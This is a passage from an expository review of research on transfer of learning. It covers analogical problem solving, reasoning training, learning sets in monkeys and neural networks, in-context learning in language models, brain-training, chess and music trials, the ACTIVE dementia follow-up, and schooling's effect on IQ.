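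| Group | Target 6 inches deep | Target then moved to 2 inches |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.10 | 6.03 |
| Explanation | 8.50 | 5.37 |
| Explanation with the extra sentence | 7.73 | 4.63 |

The explanation seemed to help at both depths, whereas Judd found a benefit only after the depth changed. The clearest difference was at the second depth, where the top and bottom groups differed by 1.4 shots, an effect size of about 0.6. Most of the other differences could easily be due to chance.

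Hendrickson and Schroeder found that every group needed about 3.1 fewer shots at the second depth than at the first. The boys with the explanation kept their lead but didn't extend it, so the results don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that knowing the theory helps transfer. Some of the improvement may not be transfer, because the second task may have been easier. The target appeared about 3 inches out of place in the deep water and only 1 inch in the shallow water. Testing a group that started in shallow water would have shown whether this difference mattered.

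### The radiation problem

The boys with the air gun had just read about refraction and were looking at a target under water, so they did not have to work out that refraction mattered. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to notice for themselves that something they know is relevant. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied this step using a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker.

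Gick and Holyoak gave people a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The intended solution was to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. Some people first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and a large force would set off the mines, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive at the same time.

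According to Pedone (2001), about 10% of people in these experiments solved the radiation problem without a story, and about 30% solved it after reading the story about the general. Roughly another 50% solved it when the experimenters told them to use the story.

Out of 100 people who read the story, perhaps 10 would have found the solution anyway, 20 used the story unprompted, and 50 used it only after the hint. So 70 people could apply the story to the tumour. The 50 who needed the hint had understood the story and could remember it, but they didn't retrieve it at the right moment. A test without a hint would have grouped them with people who had learned nothing.

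The effect of the hint is reliable, and Bauernschmidt replicated it in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. The idea of converging forces is not especially difficult. According to a summary by Davies (2003), when Gick and Holyoak asked people to solve the general's problem themselves, 49% had him divide his army.

One objection is that people in these experiments usually read the story before they have a problem in mind, which is unnatural. An engineer who has been stuck for a week may be alert to anything that helps. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people clues while they still had unsolved puzzles and found that people used some of the clues without a hint. But Gick and Holyoak had placed the story between two attempts at the radiation problem, and few people used it unprompted. Being stuck probably helps people notice the connection, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

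A small change of context can also reduce transfer. In a later experiment, people who were given the radiation problem in a different context six minutes after reading the stories showed no transfer, and those who stayed in the same context showed only a little. If transfer can fail after six minutes and a change of context, a principle learned at school may well go unused at work for years.

### Comparing several examples

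The best-known reply to this pessimism is that one example is too few. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, first tried to improve transfer from a single story by asking people to summarise it, stating the principle behind it, or adding a diagram. None of these helped much. Then they gave people two stories with the same solution and asked how the stories were alike. Many people worked out the general idea while describing the similarities, and those who did were more likely to solve the radiation problem. Stating the principle or adding a diagram was also very helpful when people had two stories.

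Readers given a single story tie the idea to armies and roads. With a second story, such as one about firefighters using many small hoses, they can see that the solution requires several weak forces meeting at one point, whether or not soldiers are involved. Psychologists call this outline a schema. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) found that people who wrote down better schemas transferred more. This evidence is partly correlational, because people who are good at describing similarities may also be good at puzzles. The experiments that varied the number of stories don't have that weakness.

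Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) consider comparison the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer, but they note that learners often study cases one at a time and so have little chance to compare them. Comparing cases takes little effort, but the benefit is narrow, because comparing stories about convergence helps only with problems that converging forces would solve.

### Teaching rules of reasoning

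Some rules apply much more widely than the one about converging forces. In *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, Nisbett asks whether people can learn abstract rules of inference and use them in everyday life. His group's experiments are the strongest laboratory evidence that they can.

Much of this work concerned the law of large numbers, the rule that large samples are a better guide than small ones. For example, one superb meal is a small sample of a restaurant's cooking and may have been unusually good for that restaurant, but a diner who is disappointed on the second visit may blame a new chef.

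Nisbett and his colleagues taught some people the rule in the abstract, showed others worked examples, and gave a third group both. Each kind of teaching improved answers to everyday problems, and the combination improved them most. People who had seen examples of only one kind of problem improved about as much on other kinds, as one would expect if they had learned the rule itself.

In the most convincing test, the researchers telephoned students on a statistics course and said they were conducting a survey about sport. One question was why baseball's best newcomer usually does worse in his second year. A good statistical answer is that an outstanding first season is partly luck. Of the students called at the start of the course, 16% gave this kind of answer, compared with 37% of those called at the end. Each student took part only once, so the improvement didn't come from repeating the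 test, and nobody had hinted that the call had anything to do with statistics. But most students at the end of the course still didn't use what they had learned.

Nisbett, Fong and colleagues (1987) argue in *Teaching reasoning* that even brief training in such rules can improve everyday reasoning. But the benefit may narrow with time. In 1991 Fong and Nisbett taught people the rule with examples from either sport or ability testing. Immediately afterwards, the field of the examples made no difference. Two weeks later people did better in the field they had trained on, although they still used the rule in the other field more than untrained people did.

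In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett tested the effects of longer training on graduate students of psychology, medicine, law and chemistry. Psychology and medical students improved greatly at reasoning about statistics and about confounded variables (causes that are hard to separate because they occur together). Psychology, medical and law students all improved at conditional logic. Chemistry students did not improve at any of these kinds of reasoning.

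The chemistry students make a useful comparison group, even though the researchers did not assign students to subjects at random. They were also doing demanding graduate work and getting older, so neither hard study in general nor maturity explains the other groups' gains. The chemistry students most likely did not make similar gains because chemists rarely have to deal with messy evidence about people, and so don't practise these rules. Lehman and colleagues considered the results support for a version of formal discipline, though a much more modest one than was used to justify teaching Latin.

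The form of the rule also matters. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes work in which people learned either the formal rules of logic or "pragmatic schemas", the researchers' term for abstract rules tied to a purpose. One such rule is "if you want to do this, you must first meet that condition", which covers both drinking ages and building permits. Teaching the schemas improved reasoning immediately and a week or two later, while teaching the formal rules didn't improve it even immediately.

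In all these experiments, people got better at problems that the rule solves, often in contexts far from the classroom. The law of large numbers is useful in medicine, sport and hiring, so learning it can produce gains in many fields without any general improvement in thinking.

### Harlow's monkeys

Thorndike and Woodworth admitted that they had tested only how well people did a second task, and that training might still help people improve at it faster. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow published an experiment that measured this in monkeys.

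Harlow showed a monkey two different objects, such as a bottle top and a small box, and let it pick up one. Food was always under the same object, and the objects swapped sides at random. After a number of trials, Harlow replaced them with a new pair. Medin (1972) notes that the first trial with each pair only provides information, because the monkey can't yet know which object has the food. Learning to learn therefore shows up from the second trial onwards.

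Harlow's monkeys worked through 344 pairs of objects. They needed many trials to learn each of the early pairs. By the end they chose correctly on the second trial more than 95% of the time, whether or not they had guessed right on the first. They had apparently learned to stay with an object if it had food under it and otherwise switch, a rule that works for any pair. Harlow called this kind of acquired readiness a learning set.

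The rise from near chance to near perfection makes this one of the clearest demonstrations of learning to learn, but the 344 problems were all the same problem with different objects. If Harlow had moved the food to the other object after every trial, the monkeys' rule would have made them wrong almost every time until they unlearned it. The monkeys also needed a lot of practice, about 3,800 trials each, to save some trials on each later problem of the same kind. Harlow gave 50 trials on each of the first 32 problems, six on each of the next 200, and about nine on each of the rest.

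### Action video games

Researchers have claimed a broader effect for action video games, in which players have to track several fast-moving things at once. In *Action video game play facilitates “learning to learn”* (2021), Zhang, Chopin and colleagues assigned people to play either action games or, as an active control, other commercial games. Both groups then practised two new tasks, one of perception and one of working memory, and the action group learned both faster. The researchers repeated the experiment with more people and a plan registered in advance, and also asked participants what effects they expected. The action group again learned faster.

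Bavelier and Green (2024), in *Learning and Transfer*, propose that action games improve players' control of attention, which helps them focus on the right things and get more information from each attempt at a new task. Players may do no better than other people at first, but they outperform them with practice.

*Past Gaming Experience and Cognition as Selective Predictors of Novel Game Learning* (2020) is less encouraging. People who played games for more hours a week learned both a new action game and a new strategy game faster. But after the researchers adjusted for how fast people learned the other game, weekly hours of play predicted only how fast they learned the strategy game. The researchers suggest that the link with the action game may be spurious.

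That adjustment is a strange way to test learning to learn, because if gaming made people faster learners in general, they would learn both games faster, and adjusting for one would remove much of the general gain from the other. The study also compared people who had chosen how much to play, so it can't show cause in either direction. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence. Its new tasks look very different from a shooting game, but they still require close attention to a screen, so the experiment doesn't show that gaming would help people learn French or contract law faster.

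### Networks that learn without changing their weights

Neural networks can acquire learning sets too. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind gave a network a version of Harlow's task that used pairs of photographs. The network was recurrent, so some of its activity carried over from one moment to the next and worked as a short-term memory. It received its own previous choice and the resulting reward as additional input.

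Reinforcement learning adjusted the network's weights over a very large number of problems. The researchers then froze the weights and presented new pairs of pictures. Like Harlow's experienced monkeys, the network guessed on the first trial and was nearly always right from the second. Only the network's activity could change during a problem, so that activity must have held the memory of which picture was rewarded. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because a slow learning process produces a second, faster one.

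The result shows that learning to learn needs no special mechanism other than memory, given a long series of related problems. It doesn't show that the faster process is general, because each new problem had the same structure as the old ones, as with the monkeys, and nothing in the training would have helped with a different kind of task.

Language models do something similar on a larger scale. If a user writes three made-up words with their translations and then a fourth word that follows the same pattern, the model can often translate it, although its weights haven't changed. This is in-context learning, the ability to do a new task from instructions or examples in the model's input. Models don't need to be trained for it directly, because text is full of lists, tables and repeated forms, and a model predicts the next word better if it picks up the patterns in the preceding text.

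In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much examples helped GPT-3. The model is long out of date, but the results show how uneven the benefit can be.

| Task | No examples | One example | 50 or 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Add three-digit numbers | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Remove stray symbols from a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
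| Restore a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

A hundred examples make it clear what to do with a word spelled backwards, so GPT-3 must have had trouble with the reversal itself. With addition, the difficulty may instead have been identifying the task. GPT-3 could already add two-digit numbers most of the time, and a single example may have done little more than show what kind of answer to give.

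Sewon Min and colleagues tested this idea in 2022. They gave models examples of tasks such as labelling a review positive or negative, but assigned the labels at random, and accuracy barely fell. In this case the examples worked much like the hint in the radiation problem, by indicating which existing ability to use. Examples must sometimes do more than this, because Jerry Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that large models will learn reversed labels from examples and call good reviews negative, while small models tend to keep using the usual labels.

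### How new the new tasks are

It is hard to tell how far a task is from a language model's training, since the training text may contain thousands of similar tasks. One solution is to train a small model from scratch on invented tasks. Shivam Garg and colleagues did this in 2022 with linear functions, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Every sequence of examples used a new random set of weights, so memorising old ones did not help. The trained model learned new functions from examples about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method for this.

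In 2023 Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the approach to several families of function. A model trained on both straight-line functions and waves could identify the family from the examples and made good predictions for either. When the researchers combined a line and a wave into one function, a combination absent from its training data, the model did badly unless one of the two dominated. It had learned to choose between the families in its training data, which is broader than anything Harlow's monkeys learned but still depends on the new task belonging to one of those families.

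Results from small models trained on a few kinds of function are a poor guide to how models trained on much of the internet behave, so other researchers have looked for tasks that are rare in ordinary text. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a Kalamang grammar book and asked them to translate. The book made the translations much better, which looks like learning a language from a textbook.

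Seth Aycock and colleagues (2025) then separated the book's grammatical explanations from its example sentences. They report that nearly all of the improvement came from the examples, which paired Kalamang sentences with translations. Newer models than the ones they tested might make better use of the explanations. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, Adrian de Wynter (2025) found that accuracy varied a good deal between formally similar tasks, which would be surprising if the models had acquired a general method for learning from examples.

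## Trials of brain training, chess and music

Some programmes are said to raise general ability rather than teach a particular rule. People practise a memory game, chess or an instrument for weeks or months, and researchers test them on reasoning, reading or arithmetic afterwards. Across hundreds of trials, the average gain on such tests is close to zero when the comparison group does something equally engaging. Researchers disagree about music, and a 20-year follow-up of older Americans found an unexpected effect on dementia.

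### Why researchers expected the programmes to work

Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, report that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. Stronger players tend to do better than weaker ones on tests of reasoning, speed, memory and knowledge. Conservatory-level musicians outscore novices on abstract reasoning, and people with better working memory tend to reason better.

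Chess and music both demand concentration and memory, so it seemed plausible that practice would strengthen these general abilities and improve everything that depends on them. This idea is close to the old theory of formal discipline. Its modern supporters point to the brain's capacity to change with experience.

Selection alone can produce the same gap, though. Suppose a town has 1,000 children. The half who are stronger at reasoning average 0.8 standard deviations above the town's mean, and the weaker half average 0.8 below it. A hundred children from the stronger half and 50 from the weaker half join a chess club. During the first year, 10 of the stronger children and 25 of the weaker ones quit because they are tired of losing. The remaining 115 members average 0.45 standard deviations above the mean, and the town's other children average 0.06 below it. The chess players are now half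 a standard deviation ahead, although nobody's reasoning has changed.

Miriam Mosing and colleagues (2016) compared identical twins who had practised music for different amounts of time. The twin who had practised more did not have a higher IQ, which suggests that the link between music and intelligence comes mostly from genes and upbringing.

### Working-memory training

The best-known evidence for brain training comes from a game called dual n-back. The player watches a square jump around a grid while listening to a series of letters, and responds whenever the position or letter matches the one n steps earlier. If n is 2, the second K in the series K, T, K is a match. When the player does well, n goes up.

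Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues (2008) had 34 young adults play this game for about 25 minutes a day for 8 to 19 days. The trained group improved by 0.65 standard deviations on a test of abstract reasoning, while 35 people who did no training improved by 0.25. The difference of 0.40 equals six IQ points. People who trained for longer gained more. Jaeggi and colleagues concluded that they had raised fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, without having people practice the test.

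The control group was passive, so motivation and expectations could explain part of the difference. David Moody also pointed out in 2009 that most participants had 10 minutes for a test that normally takes 45, so they may never have reached the harder problems.

Thomas Redick and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with an active control group. Over 20 sessions, 24 young adults practiced dual n-back and 29 others played a visual search game that also got harder as they improved. Another 20 people did no training. Both trained groups got much better at their own game, but the n-back group did not gain more than the other two groups on any of 17 tests of reasoning, memory, knowledge, speed and multitasking. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* reports a similar result, with a game of tracking moving objects as the active control. Its participants kept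 their skill at the trained games for at least six months but did not improve on the other tests.

Neither experiment was large enough to rule out a modest gain. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), found that a typical group in this field has about 20 people, but detecting an effect of 0.30 takes around 175 per group. Small trials can also overstate a treatment's benefit. If the true effect is small, such a trial will usually reach statistical significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect, and journals are more likely to publish significant results.

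Jacky Au and colleagues pooled the trials of n-back training in 2015 and found an average gain of 0.24 in fluid intelligence. A year later, Michael Dougherty and colleagues separated the trials by type of control group, and the gain disappeared in trials with active controls.

### Chess and music lessons

Sala and Gobet did similar analyses for children and young adolescents. The table shows the average gain on cognitive and school tests, in standard deviations.

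| Programme | All trials | Passive control groups | Active control groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | Not given | 0.10 (one trial) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The chess trials were the weakest, although chess looks most effective in the first column, with gains of 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in literacy. When Sala and colleagues repeated the analysis two years later with stricter standards, they excluded 18 of the 24 original studies. Many had used questionnaires instead of tests, let children choose whether to learn chess, or had no pretest. The average gain across the remaining six studies and three additional ones was 0.13. Requiring better designs therefore removed more than half of the apparent benefit, even before anyone accounted for active control groups.

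The most informative chess trial, by John Jerrim and colleagues, covered 100 English primary schools and about 4,000 pupils. Half the schools, chosen at random, gave their pupils 30 hours of chess lessons in class time, and the rest carried on as usual. A year after the lessons ended, the chess pupils did no better in national tests of mathematics, reading or science. Comparison with a passive control group usually makes a programme look more effective than it is, so the lack of any difference is persuasive. However, the pupils may have gained something that faded before the tests.

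### Separating near transfer from far transfer

Sala and colleagues then combined the meta-analyses themselves in a second-order meta-analysis, which covers 332 samples with 21,968 people. The first two of its three models cover working-memory training in typically developing children, children with learning disabilities, adults and older adults. The first model includes only gains on memory tests, which the team counts as near transfer. The second includes gains in areas such as reasoning, speed and language, which the team counts as far transfer. The third adds far-transfer results for chess, music, video games and exergames (which combine physical exercise with mental tasks).

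Sala and colleagues ran each model with and without two adjustments. To deal with placebo effects, they dropped every comparison with a passive control group. To deal with publication bias, they checked whether small trials reported larger effects than big ones, as they would if researchers had left disappointing small trials unpublished. For example, if the smallest trials average a gain of 0.30, medium-sized ones 0.20 and large ones 0.10, extending the trend to an infinitely large trial might give a gain of zero.

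| Average gain | No adjustment | Publication bias only | Active controls only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, near transfer | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working memory, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All programmes, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

About two-thirds of the near transfer remains after both adjustments, but almost none of the far transfer does. The near-zero figure for far transfer is partly a product of the method, however. Different corrections for publication bias often give different results, and when the main test found no clear evidence of a gain, Sala and colleagues generally used the estimate closest to zero. For action video games, they chose −0.01 over estimates as low as −0.43. For working-memory training in typically developing children, they chose 0.01 over 0.06 and 0.12.

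The conclusion doesn't depend on that rule. When Sala and colleagues pooled all the trials with active controls, without correcting for publication bias, the average far-transfer gain was 0.03, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.07. Even the top of that range is about one IQ point.

The second-order method also tests whether some programmes work better than others. Averages from different meta-analyses would vary a little by chance even if every programme had the same effect. For near transfer, chance accounted for only a quarter of the variation between the four populations in the unadjusted model, and children gained more than adults. For far transfer, the ten averages varied less than expected from chance alone. Sala and colleagues conclude that every programme's far-transfer effect is zero, though the test could have missed differences of a few hundredths of a standard deviation between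 programmes.

They also doubt that working-memory training improves working memory, even though it raises scores on memory tests. They argue that if capacity had increased, reasoning and schoolwork should have improved too, because working memory predicts both. That doesn't follow if working memory and reasoning are correlated only because they share a cause, since increasing memory capacity would then not improve reasoning.

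### The dispute about music

An active control group can make a programme look less effective than it is if the control activity teaches what the test measures. Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, found this problem in Sala and Gobet's 2020 meta-analysis of 54 music studies. That analysis put the average gain from music lessons at 0.18 overall, but at only 0.06 in studies with active control groups.

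Sala and Gobet had excluded tests of pitch and rhythm, since doing better on those after music lessons would be near transfer. But they had kept some comparisons in which the control group practised a skill very similar to the one tested. In several studies, for instance, one group of children had music lessons, the other practised working with the sounds in words, and both were then tested on that second skill. If the two groups had improved equally, Sala and Gobet would have recorded a gain of zero for music, even though the music group had improved on something it had not studied.

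Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 results of this kind, which raised the average from 0.18 to 0.21. They then also removed studies without a pretest and seven results with an unusually strong influence on the average, which raised it to 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.33.

They also challenged Sala and Gobet's finding that music lessons had little effect in randomised trials with passive controls. That finding rested on removing five unusually influential results and testing, one at a time, three possible explanations for the remaining variation. The computer program used to identify influential results had flagged nine. With all nine removed, the difference between randomised and other studies was no longer statistically significant.

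The criticism of the control groups is sound, but the new figure of 0.23 still mixes active and passive comparisons, so placebo effects may be inflating it. Bigand and Tillmann found no significant difference between the two kinds of control group, but a moderate difference could easily miss significance with about 40 studies. In the 21 results they removed, the music groups did 0.13 standard deviations worse than the control groups on average. They suggest that music may have helped almost as much as direct practice, but the interval around that average is −0.35 to 0.10, so music may also have been much less effective.

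The dispute leaves open the possibility that music training has a small benefit, perhaps for skills that share some processing with music, such as hearing the sounds in words. Bigand and Tillmann say only that the evidence does not rule out a causal effect, and they call for trials with fairer control groups. Their objection also applies to the music trials in the second-order meta-analysis, but not to the trials of working-memory training.

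### "A field in search of a phenomenon"

In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala went further, calling the whole subject "a field in search of a phenomenon". They were replying partly to 48 researchers who had called in 2019 for better methods and more funding, and who had argued that every programme is different and that it makes little sense to lump them together. Gobet and Sala replied that researchers should test whether the programmes' effects differ, and that their own tests had found no differences.

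Gobet and Sala use an exercise from a textbook by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter to show how easily chance can look like a pattern. Schmidt and Hunter generated 30 results at random from a single true correlation of 0.33 and presented them as studies of job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. The correlations range from −0.10 to 0.56. Significant ones seem more common in large organisations than in small ones, and a reader can easily think of reasons why. Gobet and Sala think researchers have been explaining the same kind of noise when they ask why one brain-training trial worked and another didn't.

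Some differences between laboratories are too consistent to be due to chance. A group in Padua has run more than ten studies of one working-memory programme for older adults and nearly always found medium to large gains, including on far-transfer tests. Its control groups often filled in questionnaires about their lives, which is less demanding than the training. Researchers elsewhere compared the same programme with a challenging visual search game and found a small near-transfer gain and no far transfer.

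Shawn Green and Daphne Bavelier's early studies of action video games also found much larger effects than other laboratories did. *Cognitive Training* attributes the difference to unreported results and to overlapping groups of participants presented as separate samples. It also notes that Green and Bavelier have published corrections. Bavelier's later experiment with Zhang and colleagues on learning to learn was not one of those studies.

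Au and colleagues replied in 2020 that active and passive control groups give much the same results. Gobet and Sala object that this analysis counted some trials more than once and mixed near with far transfer, which would hide a placebo effect that occurs mainly in far transfer. They also think many supposedly active control groups did activities that were too easy. This matters when reading a trial, because an "active" control group may have done anything from playing a demanding game to filling in a questionnaire.

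Training may help only some people. Jaeggi and colleagues reported in 2011 that those who improved most at the game also improved most in reasoning. But someone who was tired at the first session and rested at the last would improve on both, whether or not the training worked. Gobet and Sala add that if the average effect is zero and some people benefit, the training must be harming others, which seems unlikely. This argument holds only if the average is exactly zero. If one person in ten gained half a standard deviation and nobody else gained anything, the average gain would be 0.05 standard deviations, which is within the margin of error of the pooled results.

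These meta-analyses also provide little evidence about learning to learn, because they compare scores immediately after training instead of measuring how fast people learn their next skill. The evidence against general gains in performance is therefore much stronger than the evidence against gains in learning speed.

### Brain-training apps and people with memory problems

Commercial apps let people practise many different games, which might produce a more general gain than practising one. Sutton, Catling and colleagues (2025), in *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, tested the app Peak on 103 healthy adults aged 60 to 84. For three months, one group did the app's daily workouts of about 15 minutes, and an active control group spent at least as long on ordinary card and board games. The Peak group got better at the app's games but did not improve more than the control group on tests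 of working memory, speed, attention or finding words.

The trial did not find even near transfer, although Peak includes games much like one of the memory tests. However, the app chooses six of its 48 games at random each day, so a typical user would play each one only about 11 times in three months. With about 50 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a gain smaller than roughly half a standard deviation.

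It is unclear whether cognitive training produces far transfer in people whose abilities have already begun to decline, who might have more to gain. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight randomised trials with 722 people who had mild cognitive impairment, a condition between normal ageing and dementia. The average far-transfer gain immediately after training was 0.23, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.81. Excluding one trial, which had serious problems with missing data and reported an implausibly large gain of 1.97, reduced the average to 0.00.

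At least 12 weeks after training ended, the far-transfer effect was 0.02, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.29. Luo and colleagues say the evidence does not establish a lasting benefit. It also can't rule out a modest one, because only five trials with 397 people followed participants that long. The trials also didn't clearly demonstrate near transfer, so the training may have been too weak for these patients or the trials too small.

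### The ACTIVE trial

The ACTIVE trial (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly) enrolled 2,802 American adults aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999. Researchers randomly assigned them to memory, reasoning or speed training, or to a control group with no training. The memory group learned techniques for remembering words and texts, and the reasoning group learned to find the rule in a series. The speed group practised picking out objects on a screen in less and less time while dividing their attention. Each programme had ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks.

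Some people in each training group also had booster sessions about one and three years later, which brought the maximum to 18 sessions. According to *Chronic pain and subjective memory problems are dynamic risk factors*, the researchers offered the boosters to a random subset of those who had completed at least eight of the original ten sessions.

In February 2026, Coe (2026) reported outcomes for 2,021 of the participants, using up to 20 years of claims to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence Up To 20 Years* (2026), 239 of the 491 people in the control group (49%) had been diagnosed with dementia, compared with 105 of the 264 who had speed training with boosters (40%). None of the other groups differed significantly from the control group. Michael Marsiske, one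 of the trial's lead investigators, told Pease, in *Decades later, brain training lowers dementia risk*, that a benefit after so long had seemed implausible.

The share of people with a dementia diagnosis fell by 18%, from 49% to 40%. The 25% reduction described in news reports refers to the hazard ratio of 0.75, which compares how quickly people in the two groups received diagnoses over time. The ratio's 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.95, so the data are compatible with a 5% to 41% reduction in that rate.

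People had to complete eight sessions to be eligible for boosters. Those who did may have been healthier or more conscientious than those who dropped out, and the control group included both kinds of people, so part of the booster group's advantage may have existed before the training. Selection probably isn't the whole explanation, since the same rule applied in the memory and reasoning groups, which had no significant reduction in dementia.

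A fairer comparison is between everyone assigned to speed training and the whole control group, because random assignment created those two groups. ReachMD, a medical news outlet, reports that the hazard ratio for speed training without boosters was close to 1, the value that indicates no effect. Averaging the two halves of the speed group gives a ratio of roughly 0.87. With about 500 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

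Coe compared six groups with the control group, since each of the three programmes had people with and without boosters. Even if no training worked, the chance that at least one group would show a significant benefit would be roughly one in seven. But speed training had already stood out after ten years. *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* reports a hazard ratio of 0.71 at that point, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.998. That earlier result makes a fluke less likely, though the two results are not independent because they come from the same participants.

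Medicare claims are also an imperfect measure of dementia. *Analysis of dementia in the US population using Medicare claims* (Chen, Tysinger and colleagues, 2019) found that claims and cognitive tests gave the same overall rate of dementia, but only half of the people identified by either measure were identified by both. Such errors would tend to hide a real effect if they were random, and would create a false one only if speed training changed how likely people were to see a doctor or receive a diagnosis. About three-quarters of the participants died during the follow-up, many of them perhaps before they would have developed dementia. Outside specialists interviewed by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, urged caution, partly because some participants dropped out.

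The researchers have suggested two reasons why speed training might have worked when memory and reasoning training did not. The speed programme adjusted its difficulty to each person, while the other two taught everyone the same strategies. Speed training also builds something more like a habit, which people may keep without remembering to use it. Neither reason has much independent support. Dual n-back and Peak also adjust their difficulty, but have not produced reliable far transfer. The difference between the programmes may also be smaller than it looks, because a trial with about 250 people per group could easily fail to detect a 10 or 15% reduction in the rate of diagnosis.

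Speed training could prevent some dementia without raising general ability. *Alzheimer's disease prevention* reports that each kind of ACTIVE training improved the ability it targeted, and that people trained in reasoning or speed were still better at that ability ten years later. In *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training*, their introduction to a set of ACTIVE studies, Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019) acknowledge that cognitive training usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities or everyday life.

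Speed training could delay a dementia diagnosis in other ways. Doctors diagnose dementia when someone's thinking has declined too far for them to manage alone, so keeping one important skill might be enough to postpone a diagnosis. A woman who still notices cars at the edge of her vision may go on driving, seeing friends and doing her own shopping for longer, even if her memory and reasoning are no better than they would have been without the training. *Does Visual Speed of Processing Training Improve Health-Related Quality of Life* notes that speed training was the only one of the three programmes to affect depression and self-rated health, for up to five years. Less depression might also reduce dementia or make a diagnosis less likely. If speed training had raised general ability, trainees should have done better on the memory and reasoning tests within the first few years, long before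 most of the diagnoses.

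## Schooling as a natural experiment

Schooling is the strongest candidate for broad transfer in people because it lasts for years and covers many subjects. A Swedish school year of 180 days, at five hours a day, comes to 900 hours, while the longest course in Jaeggi's dual n-back experiment took about eight hours. Pupils also study reading, arithmetic, science and languages, whereas Jaeggi's participants practised a single game.

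Able children tend to stay at school longer, so comparing the intelligence test scores of people who stayed with those of people who left early is a misleading way to measure the effect of schooling. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, used data on 1,091 Scots, most of whom took the same intelligence test at about 11 and again at about 70. Those with higher scores at 11 went on to get more schooling (a correlation of 0.42), and that later schooling can't have caused their earlier scores. The correlations in the paper imply that each extra year of school went with a score 5.2 IQ points higher at 70, where 15 points is one standard deviation. Among people with the same score at 11, the difference was only about 1.8 points.

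### Three ways to estimate the effect

Nobody randomly assigns children to leave school early, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which some children get more schooling for reasons unrelated to their ability. In *How much does education improve intelligence*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled 28 studies with more than 600,000 participants. Some were natural experiments, and others adjusted for an earlier test score, as in the Scottish data.

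| Design | People | Average age when tested | IQ points per extra year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for an earlier test | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| Changes in schooling laws | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 | 0.9 to 3.2 |
| School-entry cutoffs | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 | 4.2 to 6.3 |

The estimate of 1.2 points assumes that the earlier test captures every relevant difference between those who stay and those who leave, but no test is that accurate. Suppose pupils who will stay for four extra years have an average ability of 115, those who will leave have an average of 95, and a fifth of the variation in each group's scores is error. If a pupil from each group scores 105, the score is probably a little too low for the one who will stay and a little too high for the one who will leave. The best guesses at their true abilities are 107 and 103. On a later test, such pupils would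 differ by four points on average, which would look like a gain of one point per year of schooling even if schooling had no effect. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* raises this problem for studies of higher education and finds a smaller effect after allowing for it.

Studies that use changes in the law largely avoid the problem, because pupils don't choose when a law changes. They assume that the law affected test scores only by lengthening schooling. Their estimates also apply only to pupils who would otherwise have left earlier, since the law didn't change how long the others stayed.

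The cutoff studies compare children who are almost the same age but in different school years. If everyone born in a calendar year starts school together, a child born on 31 December is a year ahead of one born the next day. Cahan and Cohen (1989) applied this idea to more than 12,000 Israeli children aged about 10 to 12. An extra year of school raised scores on all 12 of their tests, by about twice as much as an extra year of age. Too few children are born on the two days around a cutoff to compare directly, so researchers estimate how scores rise with age within each school year and extend that trend across the cutoff. The result depends on the trend continuing unchanged, which is hard to check.

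The 5.2-point gain also depends partly on what the tests covered. In the cutoff studies, scores rose by 6.2 points on tests of material likely to be taught at school, such as reading and arithmetic, and by 3.8 points on other tests. Multiplying any of these figures by 12 years of school would be a mistake, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains accumulate from year to year.

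### The Norwegian reform

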